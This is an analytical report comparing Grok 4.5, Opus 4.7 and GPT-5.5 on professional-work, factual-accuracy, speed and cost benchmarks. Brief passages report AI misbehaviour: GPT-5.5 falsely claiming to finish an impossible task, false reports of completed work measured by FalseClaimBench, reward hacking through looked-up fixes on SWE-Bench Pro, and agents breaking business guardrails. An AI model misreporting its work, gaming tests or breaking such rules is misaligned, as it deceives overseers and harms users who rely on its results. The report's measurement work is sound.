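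Grok 4.5's rating fell from 1543 to 1388 between versions 2 and 2.1 of GDPval-AA because the scale changed. Version 2 anchored its scale to the work of human professionals, according to systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2*. Version 2.1 instead fixes a recent DeepSeek model at 1600, according to Artificial Analysis's methodology. Opus 4.8 was also rated 1600 in July, but on the version 2 scale. Comparing that rating with Grok 4.5's current 1388 would give Opus 4.8 an expected win rate of 77%, instead of the 58% given by Grok 4.5's version 2 rating.

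The evidence for GPT-5.5 is indirect. In July, Artificial Analysis ranked Grok 4.5 fourth, between Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2 (1513), so GPT-5.5 was either in the top three or no higher than GLM-5.2. The lower position is more likely, because the announcement describes Grok 4.5 as in line with or ahead of GPT-5.5 on agentic tests. On the first version of GDPval-AA, Artificial Analysis (2026) had rated GPT-5.5 at 1785 in April, and Doroshenko's newsletter lists Opus 4.7 at about 1753. With that gap, GPT-5.5 would be expected to beat Opus 4.7 55% of the time. All three models are probably close on this kind of work.

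### AA-Briefcase

A GDPval task comes with most of what the model needs, but in many office jobs the hard part is finding the right facts in a mess of files. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AA-Briefcase* (2026) describes a test of this skill with 91 tasks from four projects. Each project simulates several weeks of work in a field such as data science or corporate strategy. The model might have to build a financial model or a board presentation from hundreds of files, including emails, meeting transcripts and Slack messages, some of which contradict each other.

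Grading starts with a checklist of whether the model followed the instructions, used the right evidence and reached the right conclusions. Two pairwise comparisons then rate the quality of the analysis and the presentation. All three results go into one Elo rating, so the formula above gives only a rough win rate for this test.

Grok 4.5 has a rating of 1276 and Opus 4.7 has 1251, which implies a win rate of about 54% for Grok 4.5, almost the same as on GDPval-AA. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1* gives narrower margins of error, about 10 points either way for most of the top models, which would put the margin on the difference at about 14. Grok 4.5's lead is therefore probably real for these tasks, but there are only four projects, and adding a fifth could change the order. Contamination is unlikely to have helped either model, because all the scored tasks and files are private.

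GPT-5.5 came fourth when the test launched in June, behind Fable 5, Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2. GLM-5.2 scored about 90 points below Opus 4.8, so GPT-5.5 was at least that far behind Opus 4.8. Neither Grok 4.5 nor version 1.1 of the test existed then, so these results don't show whether Grok 4.5 would beat GPT-5.5.

A model can get a high rating on AA-Briefcase without producing work that is good enough to use. Fable 5 led the June ranking but passed every checklist item in only 3% of tasks. On 31 of the 91 tasks, no model passed more than half of the items.

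### Bank support and data analysis

In τ³-Banking, the model works as a support agent for a financial company. It has to find the relevant rules in a large, unorganized collection of documents, then resolve the customer's problem through a series of tool calls. Grok 4.5 scored 33% in July, the highest score Artificial Analysis had recorded and two points above GPT-5.5's. That lead means very little because, if all attempts were independent, each model would need about 4,200 of them before a two-point gap exceeded the 95% margin of error.

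By the same calculation, about 320 attempts per model would be enough to establish Grok 4.5's 7.5-point lead over Opus 4.7 on the updated version.

Opus 4.7 beats Grok 4.5 on AA-AnalystAgent, 43.8% to 35.0%. The test has models use spreadsheets and documents to answer the kind of quantitative questions a business analyst gets at work. The result is awkward for SpaceXAI, whose announcement presented Excel work as one of Grok 4.5's strengths. A model could build a well-organized workbook and still draw the wrong number from it, but in financial work a wrong number is usually worse than a poorly organized workbook.

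### AutomationBench-AA and broken rules

Zapier sells software that connects other companies' apps to automate routine work. *AutomationBench* (Shepard and Salimans, 2026) presents a test that Zapier built from its customers' common requests, covering sales, marketing, operations, support, finance and human resources. *Announcing AutomationBench-AA* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) describes an independent run on 657 private tasks. The model works in simulated versions of 40 apps, including Gmail, Slack and Salesforce, and has to figure out how to use each one. Some of the records it finds are irrelevant or misleading.

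When the model finishes, a program checks whether the right data ended up in the right place. The nearly 12,000 checks are either objectives, which the model must achieve, or guardrails, which are business rules it must not break. For example, a hypothetical task might be to email a reminder to every customer with an overdue invoice, except those disputing the bill. One objective would be that a certain overdue customer has received the email, and one guardrail would be that a customer disputing the bill has not. The guardrail check passes before the model starts, but fails if the model emails that customer.

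The main score is the share of objectives a model completes without breaking any guardrails. Fable 5 completed 73% of its objectives but scored only 48.6% because it broke guardrails.

Artificial Analysis published its first results two days before Grok 4.5 came out, with Opus 4.8 at 48.5% and GPT-5.5 at 42.1%. Handy AI reported a score of 51.4% for Grok 4.5 the day after the launch, which would put it in first place, ahead of Fable 5. Artificial Analysis's page for the model now gives 57.9% (rounded to 58% on the comparison page *GPT-5.6 Sol (Max) vs. Grok 4.5 (High)*). The test or its grading has probably changed since July, so the newer score can't replace the 51.4%, but it is further evidence that Grok 4.5 is strong on this test.

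If Grok 4.5's score of 51.4% is right, its nine-point lead over GPT-5.5 is probably real. With 657 tasks and one attempt at each, the margin of error on the difference between two models is at most about 5.5 points. Grok 4.5's 2.9-point lead over Opus 4.8 is within that margin. Opus 4.7 doesn't seem to have a score, though it would probably score lower than Grok 4.5.

Handy AI also reported that Grok 4.5 broke 0.63 rules per task, compared with 0.55 for Opus 4.8, or about 414 violations against 361 over the whole test. Artificial Analysis measured a higher rate for GPT-5.5, 0.66 per task or about 434 violations, so the newsletter's claim that Grok 4.5 had the worst rate in the comparison is true only if GPT-5.5 is left out. The worst model in Artificial Analysis's July results broke 1.26 rules per task. Gemini 3.5 Flash had the lowest rate among the leading models, at 0.46.

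A company that wants a model to work unsupervised might care more about this rate than about the main score. Even the most careful of these models broke a rule about once every two tasks. Grok 4.5's rate is somewhat worse than Opus 4.8's and about the same as GPT-5.5's. The 0.63 is less certain than the other rates because it comes only from the newsletter.

### Banking, law and consulting

Mercor, a company that hires professionals to train and test AI models, runs APEX-Agents, a test made up of long tasks in investment banking, corporate law and management consulting. Mercor's *Grok 4.5 and GPT-5.6 land on APEX* ranked Grok 4.5 seventh, with 34.2% of tasks completed on a single attempt. GPT-5.5 completed 38.5%.

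With 480 shared tasks, the margin of error for the difference between two models is at most about six points, so GPT-5.5's 4.3-point lead is close to the limit of what chance could produce. Mercor's announcement doesn't include a result for Opus 4.7.

Mercor reports two scores for each field. The completion rate is the share of tasks in which the model's work meets every grading criterion. The average score gives partial credit, so a report that met three of four equally weighted criteria would score 75% but count as a failure in the completion rate.

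| Field | Tasks completed | Average score | Average on uncompleted tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment banking | 37.3% | 44.2% | 11% |
| Corporate law | 25.4% | 52.2% | 36% |
| Management consulting | 39.9% | 56.2% | 27% |

The last column is calculated from the other two. In law, Grok 4.5 completed 25.4% of the tasks. Each of these scores 100%, so together they contribute 25.4 points to the average of 52.2. The other 26.8 points come from the 74.6% of tasks it did not complete, so its average score on those tasks is about 36% (26.8 / 74.6).

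This is how Grok 4.5 can average more than half marks in law and still complete only a quarter of the tasks. The 52.2% average includes the tasks it completed. On the rest, it earned about a third of the credit, so it usually wasn't close to finishing. Mercor therefore overstates the result when it writes that the model "already completes most of each legal task" and only fails to finish. Mercor is right that law has the most partly finished work. In banking, Grok 4.5 either completed a task or got almost nothing for it.

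GPT-5.5 seems to do better than Grok 4.5 in law by average score as well. Mercor writes that GPT-5.6 Sol matches GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 in law and consulting, with 60.2% in law and 59.5% in consulting. These must be average scores, because they are far too high to be completion rates when Sol's overall completion rate is 37.7%. If GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 score about the same as Sol, both are around eight points ahead of Grok 4.5 in law and three in consulting. Opus 4.8 is also six points ahead of Grok 4.5 in investment banking, with an average of 50.6%.

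Grok 4.5 did much better on Mercor's software test, APEX-SWE, where it came second to Fable 5 with 51.2%, plus or minus 6.0. Half of the score comes from Integration tasks, which involve building systems in several steps, and half from Observability tasks, which involve diagnosing and fixing faults. Grok 4.5's 65.0% on Integration was the highest Mercor had recorded, and its 37.3% on Observability ranked third. Mercor gave no scores for Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5 in this announcement, but if both were on the leaderboard, second place means Grok 4.5 beat them. GPT-5.6 Sol, which is newer than GPT-5.5, scored 39.7% at a comparable effort setting.

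The difference between second place in software and seventh in professional services fits with the emphasis on software in Grok 4.5's training.

### Harvey's legal benchmark

Harvey, which makes AI software for law firms, released its Legal Agent Benchmark in May 2026. On the day Grok 4.5 launched, Free Press Journal reported that SpaceXAI said the model ranked first on the benchmark. The report gave no score, list of competitors or description of the setup, so it is unclear what the ranking was based on. The text of SpaceXAI's launch announcement doesn't contain the claim, though the company may have made it in an image or a separate post, or removed it later.

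The benchmark has several versions, so the setup matters. In one example task, one company is buying another, and the model must read the target's contracts and an internal memo. It must find every clause that restricts a change of owner or the transfer of the contract, then write a report for the deal team. Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra (2026), who presented Harvey's first results, counted a task as passed only if the work met every required criterion.

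This standard makes scores very low. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 met 91.1% of the individual criteria but passed only 7.5% of the tasks. On a hypothetical task with 28 criteria, a model with a 91.1% chance of meeting each one, independently of the others, would meet all of them only about 7% of the time.

Fable 5 led those results with 14.2%, or 17 of the 120 tasks. Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2 passed nine each. A model could move up several places by passing a few more tasks, which is another reason to want the score behind SpaceXAI's claim.

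These results came out on 7 July, the day before Grok 4.5 was released, and Artificial Analysis doesn't seem to have published a score for the model since. According to Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark*, the test now gives no credit for work containing an invented fact or other error that would mislead the reader on an important point, so new scores aren't comparable with July's.

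Vals AI, another evaluation company, runs a version closer to Harvey's own, with Harvey's document tools and two AI judges. Vals AI warns in *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026) that its results aren't comparable with those of Artificial Analysis. It lists 33 models, but not Grok 4.5, Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5.

The gap between two models can depend heavily on the version of the benchmark. Among later models, Grok 4.7 leads GPT-6 Astra by 11 points on the Vals AI leaderboard (18.3% of tasks passed against 7.1%), but by less than one point on the current version from Artificial Analysis (9.4% against 8.6%). SpaceXAI's claim may well have been true of one version in July, but it is weak evidence of how Grok 4.5 compares with Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5 at legal work in general.

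### Laboratory methods

No academic study seems to have compared all three models on professional work. *BenchBench-Protocol* (Sivakumar, Singhal and colleagues, 2026), which included Grok 4.5, tested whether models can adapt laboratory methods. Its 149 tasks are based on changes that scientists had made to published methods during their own experiments, and at least two reviewers with PhDs checked each task.

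The model receives a published method and a question from a scientist who wants to change or extend the method. It can search the web and answers in free text. A good answer has to account for how a change in one step affects the later ones. A grading model gives zero, one or two points for each criterion, and more important criteria have more weight. Each model made ten attempts at every task.

Grok 4.5 came seventh of nine models, with an average of 38.9%. Claude Opus 5 scored 59.2% and GPT-5.6 Sol 47.1%. Grok 4.5 took in more text per attempt than any other model whose usage the researchers could compare, probably because it searched so often, so too little searching is unlikely to explain its result.

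GPT-5.6 Terra was both the grader and one of the nine models tested. To check for bias, Sivakumar and colleagues had Opus 5 regrade 20 of the tasks. Opus 5 gave every model a higher score than Terra had, with the largest increase, 11 points, going to itself. Grok 4.5's score on those tasks rose by four points, but its rank fell from sixth to seventh.

The study did not include Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5. Opus 5 came out two versions after Opus 4.7, so its 20-point lead doesn't contradict Musk's claim.

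## Factual accuracy and willingness to say "I don't know"

Axios reported that Musk called Grok 4.5 "maximally truth-seeking" compared with its competitors. AA-Omniscience, an outside test relevant to this claim, has models answer hard factual questions from memory. Grok 4.5 and Opus 4.7 both score 26 overall, and GPT-5.5 scores 20. Grok 4.5 gave more right answers than Opus 4.7, but also more wrong ones.

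### How AA-Omniscience works

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes 6,000 questions developed at Artificial Analysis. They cover 42 topics in six fields: business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and a combined field of science, engineering and mathematics. An AI agent running on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources, and they are meant to be hard enough that only an expert would know the answer. One asks which 2020 Privy Council case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law. Another asks what type of error JavaScript gives when a program uses the delete operator on super.prop.

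The model has no search tool or documents. Its instructions are to give only the answer, or to make clear that it doesn't know, because admitting this is better than giving a wrong answer. A second model then grades each response as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. For example, one question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place, and the right answer is 24.8. "25" is partially correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and a statement that the model isn't certain counts as not attempted.

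Three measures come from these grades. If *c*, *p*, *i* and *a* are the numbers of correct, partially correct, incorrect and unattempted questions, and *N* is the total, then:

- accuracy = *c* / *N*
- hallucination rate = *i* / (*p* + *i* + *a*)
- index = 100 × (*c* − *i*) / *N*

The index runs from −100 to 100. A model that declines every question scores 0, and so does a model that gets half of them right and half wrong.

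### What Grok 4.5's 54% means

Artificial Analysis reported an accuracy of 52% and a hallucination rate of 54% for Grok 4.5. The hallucination rate covers only the 48% of questions that the model did not answer correctly. Grok 4.5 gave a wrong answer to 54% of those, or about 26% of all questions. On the remaining 22%, it declined or gave a partially correct answer. Subtracting the 26% wrong from the 52% right gives the index score of 26.

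Handy AI made a different mistake when it described the figure as the hallucination rate "on unanswerable questions". Every question in the test has a single correct answer. The newsletter also ranked this rate worst in a comparison that again left out GPT-5.5.

Grok 4.3, the previous model, answered 35% of questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 25%. So it answered about 16% of all questions wrong (25% of the remaining 65%) and declined or partially answered the other 49%. From Grok 4.3 to Grok 4.5, the share of right answers rose by 17 points and the share of wrong answers rose by about 10.

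Grok 4.5 answers many more questions than Grok 4.3. It recalls more facts but also gives more wrong answers, and any given answer is about as likely to be wrong as one from Grok 4.3. Excluding partial answers, 33% of Grok 4.5's answers were wrong (26 out of 78), compared with 32% of Grok 4.3's.

Artificial Analysis calls this a common pattern in larger models, and Grok 4.5 is about three times the size of its predecessor. But size doesn't make it inevitable. According to Artificial Analysis' *Opus 4.7* (2026), Anthropic cut the hallucination rate from 61% in Opus 4.6 to 36% in Opus 4.7 while accuracy stayed the same. The rate fell because Opus 4.7 declined to answer more often. SpaceXAI had also produced very cautious models before. In April 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* listed a version of Grok 4.20 with the lowest hallucination rate of any model, 17%.

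### The three models compared

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Hallucination rate | Index | Wrong, as a share of right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 52% | 26% | 22% | 54% | 26 | 33% |
| Opus 4.7 | 46% | 20% | 35% | 36% | 26 | 30% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57% | 37% | 6% | 86% | 20 | 39% |

Artificial Analysis's announcement gives only an index score and a hallucination rate for Opus 4.7. Its accuracy of about 46% is calculated from those figures and is the only value consistent with both. GPT-5.5's accuracy and hallucination rate come from Artificial Analysis's *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is the new leading AI model* (2026), and its index score comes from DeepLearning.AI's *GPT-5.5 Outperforms, Hallucinates*.

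The models differ less in practice than in their hallucination rates. GPT-5.5's rate of 86% is more than twice Opus 4.7's 36%, but 39% of GPT-5.5's answers were wrong, compared with 30% of Opus 4.7's. GPT-5.5 gets more questions right, which leaves fewer that it could decline to answer. Grok 4.5's answers are only slightly less reliable than Opus 4.7's.

The tie between Grok 4.5 and Opus 4.7 depends on the index's scoring, which adds one point for each right answer and subtracts one for each wrong answer. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a future version could subtract only half a point, which would give Grok 4.5 and GPT-5.5 about 39 each and Opus 4.7 about 36. With a two-point penalty, Opus 4.7 would score 6, Grok 4.5 would score 0 and GPT-5.5 would score −17. Someone who checks every answer anyway might prefer GPT-5.5, but someone who relies on unchecked answers should prefer Opus 4.7.

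These differences are too large to be due to chance. With 6,000 questions, the margin of error is about one point for the percentages of right and wrong answers and about two points for the index. Jackson and colleagues also found that repeated runs gave almost identical index scores.

The three results are reasonably comparable because they all come from the original set of 6,000 questions. Artificial Analysis ran Opus 4.7 at "max" effort and GPT-5.5 at "xhigh". Its announcement for Grok 4.5 doesn't give a setting, but its comparison pages list the model at "high". The company tested Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 in April and Grok 4.5 in July, and the grading model may have changed in between. The questions could also slightly favor GPT-5.5, because an earlier GPT model wrote them.

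Later scores don't belong in the same table because Artificial Analysis switched to a newer grading model in August and released a second version of the test in October. The company's methodology lists 3,000 questions for the new version. Most models score lower on it because the company removed questions that had become too easy, according to *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. The lowest hallucination rate on the new version is 4%, for Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

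### When the model can look things up

SpaceXAI sells Grok 4.5 mainly for coding and office work, where a model can usually check facts. To answer the JavaScript question, for example, a coding agent can run the line of code and read the error. A high hallucination rate on a test without tools is therefore weak evidence of how often the model would make mistakes when it has tools.

Jackson and colleagues argue that memory still matters. A model may need to recognize an acronym before it can search for the right thing. An overconfident model may also answer from memory when it should have searched. If so, Grok 4.5 would skip more necessary searches than Opus 4.7, but AA-Omniscience can't test this because it gives models no tools.

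The office tests show no clear effect of this kind. Grok 4.5 and Opus 4.7 are within a point of each other on reasoning over long documents, where the model is given the facts. Opus 4.7 leads on AA-AnalystAgent by seven of 80 questions, which could be chance. The lead could also reflect greater consistency or skill, because Artificial Analysis counts a question only if the model answers it correctly in all five attempts.

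No outside test of factual accuracy with search seems to have compared the three models. SpaceXAI itself ran DeepSearchQA, which requires a model to combine information from several searches. Its model card of 14 July gave 87.8% for GPT-5.5, 85.3% for Grok 4.5 and 84.8% for Opus 4.8. The revised card, published six days later, gave 38.4% for Grok 4.5 and 40.7% for Opus 4.8, and dropped GPT-5.5.

The new scores are probably a copying error. They are identical to the two models' RelBench scores, which appear one page earlier in the revised card. RelBench is an unrelated test of predictions from databases. According to a footnote, SpaceXAI used its own implementation of DeepSearchQA, which could explain why the scores changed but not why both models' scores match RelBench exactly. The earlier scores are more plausible, and they put Grok 4.5 about level with Opus 4.8. Neither card includes a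 score for Opus 4.7.

SpaceXAI also reports that Grok 4.5 made unsupported claims in 0.98% of its responses to requests for information, compared with 1.14% for GPT-5.5 and 3.35% for Opus 4.8. This doesn't contradict the 54% from Artificial Analysis. The closest equivalent on AA-Omniscience is the 26% of all questions that Grok 4.5 got wrong, and that benchmark's questions were chosen because they are hard. SpaceXAI doesn't describe its questions or say how many there were, so its result is difficult to interpret.

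For coding, false reports about the work may matter more than wrong facts. SpaceXAI's FalseClaimBench compares a model's reports of its work, such as fixing a bug or running a command, with the state of the files. Grok 4.5 scored 84%, GPT-5.5 65% and Opus 4.8 59%. The revised card defines the score as the percentage of reports that are fully true, so about one in six of Grok 4.5's reports contained something false. SpaceXAI designed and ran this test, and no outside group seems to have repeated it.

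Apollo Research, an outside group that tests AI models for deception, gave GPT-5.5 an impossible programming task. The model reported that it had finished the task in 29% of samples, up from 7% for GPT-5.4, according to *GPT-5.5 Outperforms, Hallucinates*.

### The model card

SpaceXAI released Grok 4.5 without a model card, according to Handy AI and Park (2026) in *SpaceXAI Ships Grok 4.5 at $2/$6*. Handy AI advised against using the model for regulated work that required one. The engineer Addy Osmani praised the model in *Notes on Grok 4.5* but asked the company to publish its safeguards. Nolan (2025) had made the same complaint about Grok 4 a year earlier in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*.

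The criticism was accurate at the time, but SpaceXAI published a model card on 14 July, six days after the launch. It also published one for the successor, the *Grok 4.6 Model Card*.

The Grok 4.5 card is mostly about the model's capabilities. Detailing them is its stated "primary purpose", and the results for coding, office work and research come before those for safety. By contrast, xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), from three months earlier, assessed safety under the headings of malicious use and loss of control.

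The safety results are good, but SpaceXAI produced nearly all of them itself. The company reports that Grok 4.5 complied with 1.1% of harmful requests, and with 0.73% when testers used jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). In a test of whether the model lies under pressure, it was dishonest in 0.67% of cases, excluding responses where it was obviously playing a role. Misleading information from a user lowered its accuracy by an average of 0.01%. The model card gives no scores for other models on these four tests, so the results can't be used to judge whether Grok 4.5 is safer or more honest than Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5.

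The card also says that Grok 4.5 is not intended to make high-stakes decisions in medicine, law or finance without human oversight. Results from AA-Omniscience, which covers health, law and business, support that warning, but the card doesn't include them.

Anthropic published its system card for Opus 4.7 much sooner. Mashable (2026) reported on it the day after the model came out. The article gives an honesty rate of 92% and notes that Anthropic provides no single hallucination rate, because there are several types of hallucination. The 92% can't be compared with SpaceXAI's figures, since the two companies used different tests.

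SpaceXAI's revised card directly compares the three models on one benchmark, CyberGym, citing the system cards for Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 as sources. CyberGym measures how often a model can reproduce known security flaws in software. Grok 4.5 scored 80.4%, GPT-5.5 73.7% and Opus 4.7 73.1%. A higher score means the model is more useful for finding flaws, whether the user wants to fix or exploit them.

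The revised card also fills some gaps in the comparison with GPT-5.5. It lists GPT-5.5 at 12% on SWE Marathon, against 29% for Grok 4.5, and at 40.8% on Mercor's software test, against 51.2%. On GDPval-AA v2, it lists ratings of 1493 for GPT-5.5 and 1535 for Grok 4.5, which implies that judges would prefer Grok 4.5's work about 56% of the time.

According to a footnote, SpaceXAI tested Grok 4.5 on SWE-Bench Pro with controls against reward hacking. The footnote links to Cursor's study of models that looked up existing fixes. If SpaceXAI's controls blocked the same lookup routes as in that study, looked-up fixes contributed little to Grok 4.5's 64.7% score.

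## Speed, token use and cost

When Grok 4.5 came out, it produced text more than twice as fast as Opus 4.7, which supports the "much faster" part of Musk's claim. But in Artificial Analysis's coding tests, the two models took almost exactly the same time to finish a task, and GPT-5.5 finished sooner than either. Grok 4.5's clearest advantage was its cost per task, which was well under half of Opus 4.7's.

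How long a job takes depends on both the model's output speed and the number of tokens it writes. A model that writes 100 tokens per second and needs 60,000 tokens will write for ten minutes, while one that writes 50 per second and needs 15,000 will write for five. Running tests and other commands takes extra time, however fast the model is.

### Tokens per second

SpaceXAI advertised a speed of 80 tokens per second for Grok 4.5, but outside measurements around the launch were higher. *Grok 4.5, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, and Fable 5 tested* (Rocky, 2026) cites a test by the AI platform TryAI that measured 110 tokens per second for Grok 4.5, 53 for GPT-5.5 and 47 for Opus 4.8. LLMBase's *Grok 4.5 (high) vs. GPT-5.5 (xhigh)* lists about 110 for Grok 4.5 and 72 for GPT-5.5, and Handy AI reported roughly 90 for Grok 4.5.

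None of these covers Opus 4.7. The closest earlier figure is from June, when the aggregator LMSpeed, citing Artificial Analysis, listed it at 45.6 tokens per second. By that figure, Grok 4.5 was about two to two and a half times as fast.

| Output speed, tokens per second | Grok 4.5 | Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| June and July 2026, several testers | 90–110 | 46 | 53–72 |
| December 2026, Artificial Analysis | 73 | 84 | 86 |

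Grok 4.5 led on output speed in the summer, when Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.5 (high) API 제공업체 벤치마킹 및 분석*, the Korean edition of its speed results, listed it at 59.5. By December, Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 were both faster. Output speed depends on how much hardware a company assigns to a model and how many customers share it, so it can change while the model stays the same. Customers who moved to newer models may have freed capacity for Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5.

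Speed also depends on the provider. Artificial Analysis measured Grok 4.5 only on SpaceXAI's service, but several companies serve Opus 4.7. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 4.7 (Adaptive Reasoning, Max Effort) Benchmarks y análisis* reports one set of measurements in which Google delivered 66.0 tokens per second and Anthropic 50.6.

The amount of text in a token varies between models. Anthropic changed how Opus 4.7 splits text, so the same passage can take up to 1.35 times as many tokens as it did in Opus 4.6. This makes Opus 4.7 look faster in tokens per second but less efficient in tokens per task than Opus 4.6. It is unclear how much text a Grok 4.5 token covers.

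For short questions, the time a model spends thinking matters more than output speed. In December, Artificial Analysis measured 5.3 seconds before Grok 4.5 began its answer, compared with 12.0 seconds for Opus 4.7 at "max". Artificial Analysis' *GPT-5.5* lists 39.1 seconds for GPT-5.5 at "xhigh". At December's speeds, a 500-token answer would take about 12 seconds from Grok 4.5 (5.3 + 500/73), 18 from Opus 4.7 and 45 from GPT-5.5. But GPT-5.5 at medium effort would also take about 12 seconds, so much of the difference comes from the effort settings.

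### Time and cost of a coding task

At launch, Artificial Analysis reported that Grok 4.5 in Grok Build cost $2.49 and used 1.9 million tokens per task on its Coding Agent Index, compared with $5.07 and 6.2 million tokens for GPT-5.5 in Codex. The same article also gives $2.59 for Grok 4.5, but the difference is too small to affect the comparison.

The article has no figures for Opus 4.7. In May, *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* put the model's cost at $4.14 per task, but the index did not yet include DeepSWE, which has long tasks. Comparing that figure with Grok 4.5's $2.49 would probably understate Grok 4.5's saving. Version 1.4 of the index, used in August and September, allows a fairer comparison. The results are on two Japanese-language comparison pages from Artificial Analysis, *Claude CodeとGrok Build* and *CodexとGrok Build*.

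| Model and effort | Harness | Index score | Cost per task | Minutes per task | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (high) | Grok Build | 64 | $2.44 | 15.5 | 3.6M |
| Opus 4.7 (max) | Claude Code | 52 | $5.92 | 15.8 | 16.1M |
| Opus 4.7 (medium) | Claude Code | 42 | $1.80 | 6.7 | 4.6M |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | Codex | 61 | $4.75 | 10.2 | 12.2M |
| GPT-5.5 (medium) | Codex | 55 | $2.65 | 6.4 | 6.9M |
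| Opus 4.8 (max) | Claude Code | 62 | $7.72 | 23.1 | 17.9M |
| Opus 4.8 (high) | Claude Code | 58 | $3.78 | 12.7 | 9.2M |

On average, Grok 4.5 finished a task only 18 seconds sooner than Opus 4.7 at "max", so it was not "much faster" by this measure. It took about five minutes longer than GPT-5.5 at its top setting. It was much faster than Opus 4.8 at "max" but slower than Opus 4.8 at "high".

This is surprising, because Grok 4.5 used less than a quarter as many tokens as Opus 4.7. But most of the tokens in these totals are earlier parts of the conversation that the harness resends each round, rather than text the model writes. The provider can process these quickly by reusing saved work. Artificial Analysis notes that an agent with a fast model can still be slow if it takes more steps or uses its tools more. The speed of each company's service on the day of the test would also matter.

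Grok 4.5 and Opus 4.7 tied on time, so speed is a less likely explanation for Grok 4.5's lead on the official Terminal-Bench leaderboard. It is still possible, because the times are averages over three tests and Grok 4.5 could be faster on Terminal-Bench.

Grok 4.5 cost 59% less than Opus 4.7 at "max" and 49% less than GPT-5.5 at "xhigh", and it solved more tasks than Opus 4.7. Dividing the cost by the index score gives about $3.80 per solved task for Grok 4.5, $7.80 for GPT-5.5 and $11.40 for Opus 4.7. Opus 4.7's figure is high partly because of its weak results in Claude Code.

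The price gap is narrower when Opus 4.7 runs in another harness, OpenCode. Artificial Analysis' *Grok Build vs. Opencode* reports that, on version 1.3 of the index, Opus 4.7 at medium effort in OpenCode scored 50, cost $2.93 per task and took 12.2 minutes. Grok 4.5 scored 64, cost $2.59 and took 16.5 minutes. Opus 4.7 was therefore faster at nearly the same price, but produced fewer working solutions.

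The token totals in the table look too high. Between the launch article and version 1.4, they roughly doubled for Grok 4.5, GPT-5.5 and Fable 5, while the costs hardly changed. Even at $0.50 per million, the lowest rate Anthropic charges for input, Opus 4.7's 16.1 million tokens would cost about $8, but Artificial Analysis reports a cost of $5.92. The newer totals may count some tokens twice. If so, the ratios between models are still informative, because the totals rose by similar factors.

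Grok 4.5 was cheaper per task because it used far fewer tokens, even though its tokens cost more on average. In the launch figures, it cost $1.31 per million tokens ($2.49 / 1.9), compared with $0.82 for GPT-5.5. In the version 1.4 figures, it cost nearly twice as much per token as Opus 4.7.

Office work and exam-style questions involve shorter runs. In July, Artificial Analysis put Grok 4.5's cost on the broader Intelligence Index at $0.31 per task. Osmani mistakenly gave that figure as the model's cost on the Coding Agent Index, where it was about eight times as high. There is no directly comparable cost for Opus 4.7, though Artificial Analysis found in April that GPT-5.5 cost 30% less than Opus 4.7 to run on the Intelligence Index.

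### SpaceXAI's token comparison

SpaceXAI reported that Grok 4.5 wrote an average of 15,954 output tokens per task on SWE-Bench Pro, compared with 67,020, or 4.2 times as many, for Opus 4.8 at "max". Opus 4.8 is not the model Musk named, and there seems to be no equivalent figure for Opus 4.7.

Comparing Grok 4.5 with Opus 4.8 at the "max" setting also favors Grok. In Artificial Analysis's coding tests, Opus 4.8 used about half as many tokens at "high" as at "max" and scored only four points lower. If its output on SWE-Bench Pro shrank by the same share, Grok 4.5's token advantage would drop from a factor of 4.2 to about 2.2. That is close to the "roughly 2x" advantage over comparable models that SpaceXAI claims elsewhere in its announcement.

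At list prices, the output would cost:

- Grok 4.5: 15,954 × $6 / 1,000,000 = $0.10
- Opus 4.8: 67,020 × $25 / 1,000,000 = $1.68

This makes Opus 4.8 look 17 times as expensive as Grok 4.5, which is a large exaggeration because it leaves out input, and a coding model takes in much more text than it produces. When Artificial Analysis counted everything, Opus 4.8 at "max" cost about three times as much as Grok 4.5. The tasks were different, but that is a better guide to the total cost.

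SpaceXAI also claimed that Grok 4.5 solves tasks in "under half the number of steps" of comparable models. Artificial Analysis counted 61 rounds per task for Grok 4.5, 112 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 152 for Opus 5, so the claim holds against Opus 5 but not against GPT-5.6 Sol. Both are newer than the models in Musk's comparison.

### List prices and a long task

Developers charge less for cached input (text the service has recently processed and can reuse) than for new input, and more for output. LLM Reference lists Grok 4.5's launch prices, which double when a request exceeds 200,000 tokens. Anthropic charges $5 for new input and $25 for output on Opus 4.7, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.5* lists $5 and $30 for GPT-5.5.

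| Price per million tokens | New input | Cached input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5, requests up to 200,000 tokens | $2 | $0.50 | $6 |
| Grok 4.5, longer requests | $4 | $1 | $12 |
| Opus 4.7 | $5 | $0.50 | $25 |
| GPT-5.5 | $5 | $0.50 | $30 |

The cached prices for Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 are calculated from Artificial Analysis's average prices, which assume 70% cached input, 20% new input and 10% output. Grok 4.5 therefore had no price advantage at launch on cached input, which makes up most of the tokens in coding work.

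Suppose a long coding task takes 60 rounds and uses 6 million tokens of cached input, 200,000 of new input and 50,000 of output. If every request stays below 200,000 tokens, Grok 4.5 costs $3.00 for the cached input, $0.40 for the new input and $0.30 for the output, or $3.70 in total. The same tokens cost $5.25 with Opus 4.7. Grok 4.5 is 30% cheaper for this task, although its list prices for new input and output are 60% and 76% lower.

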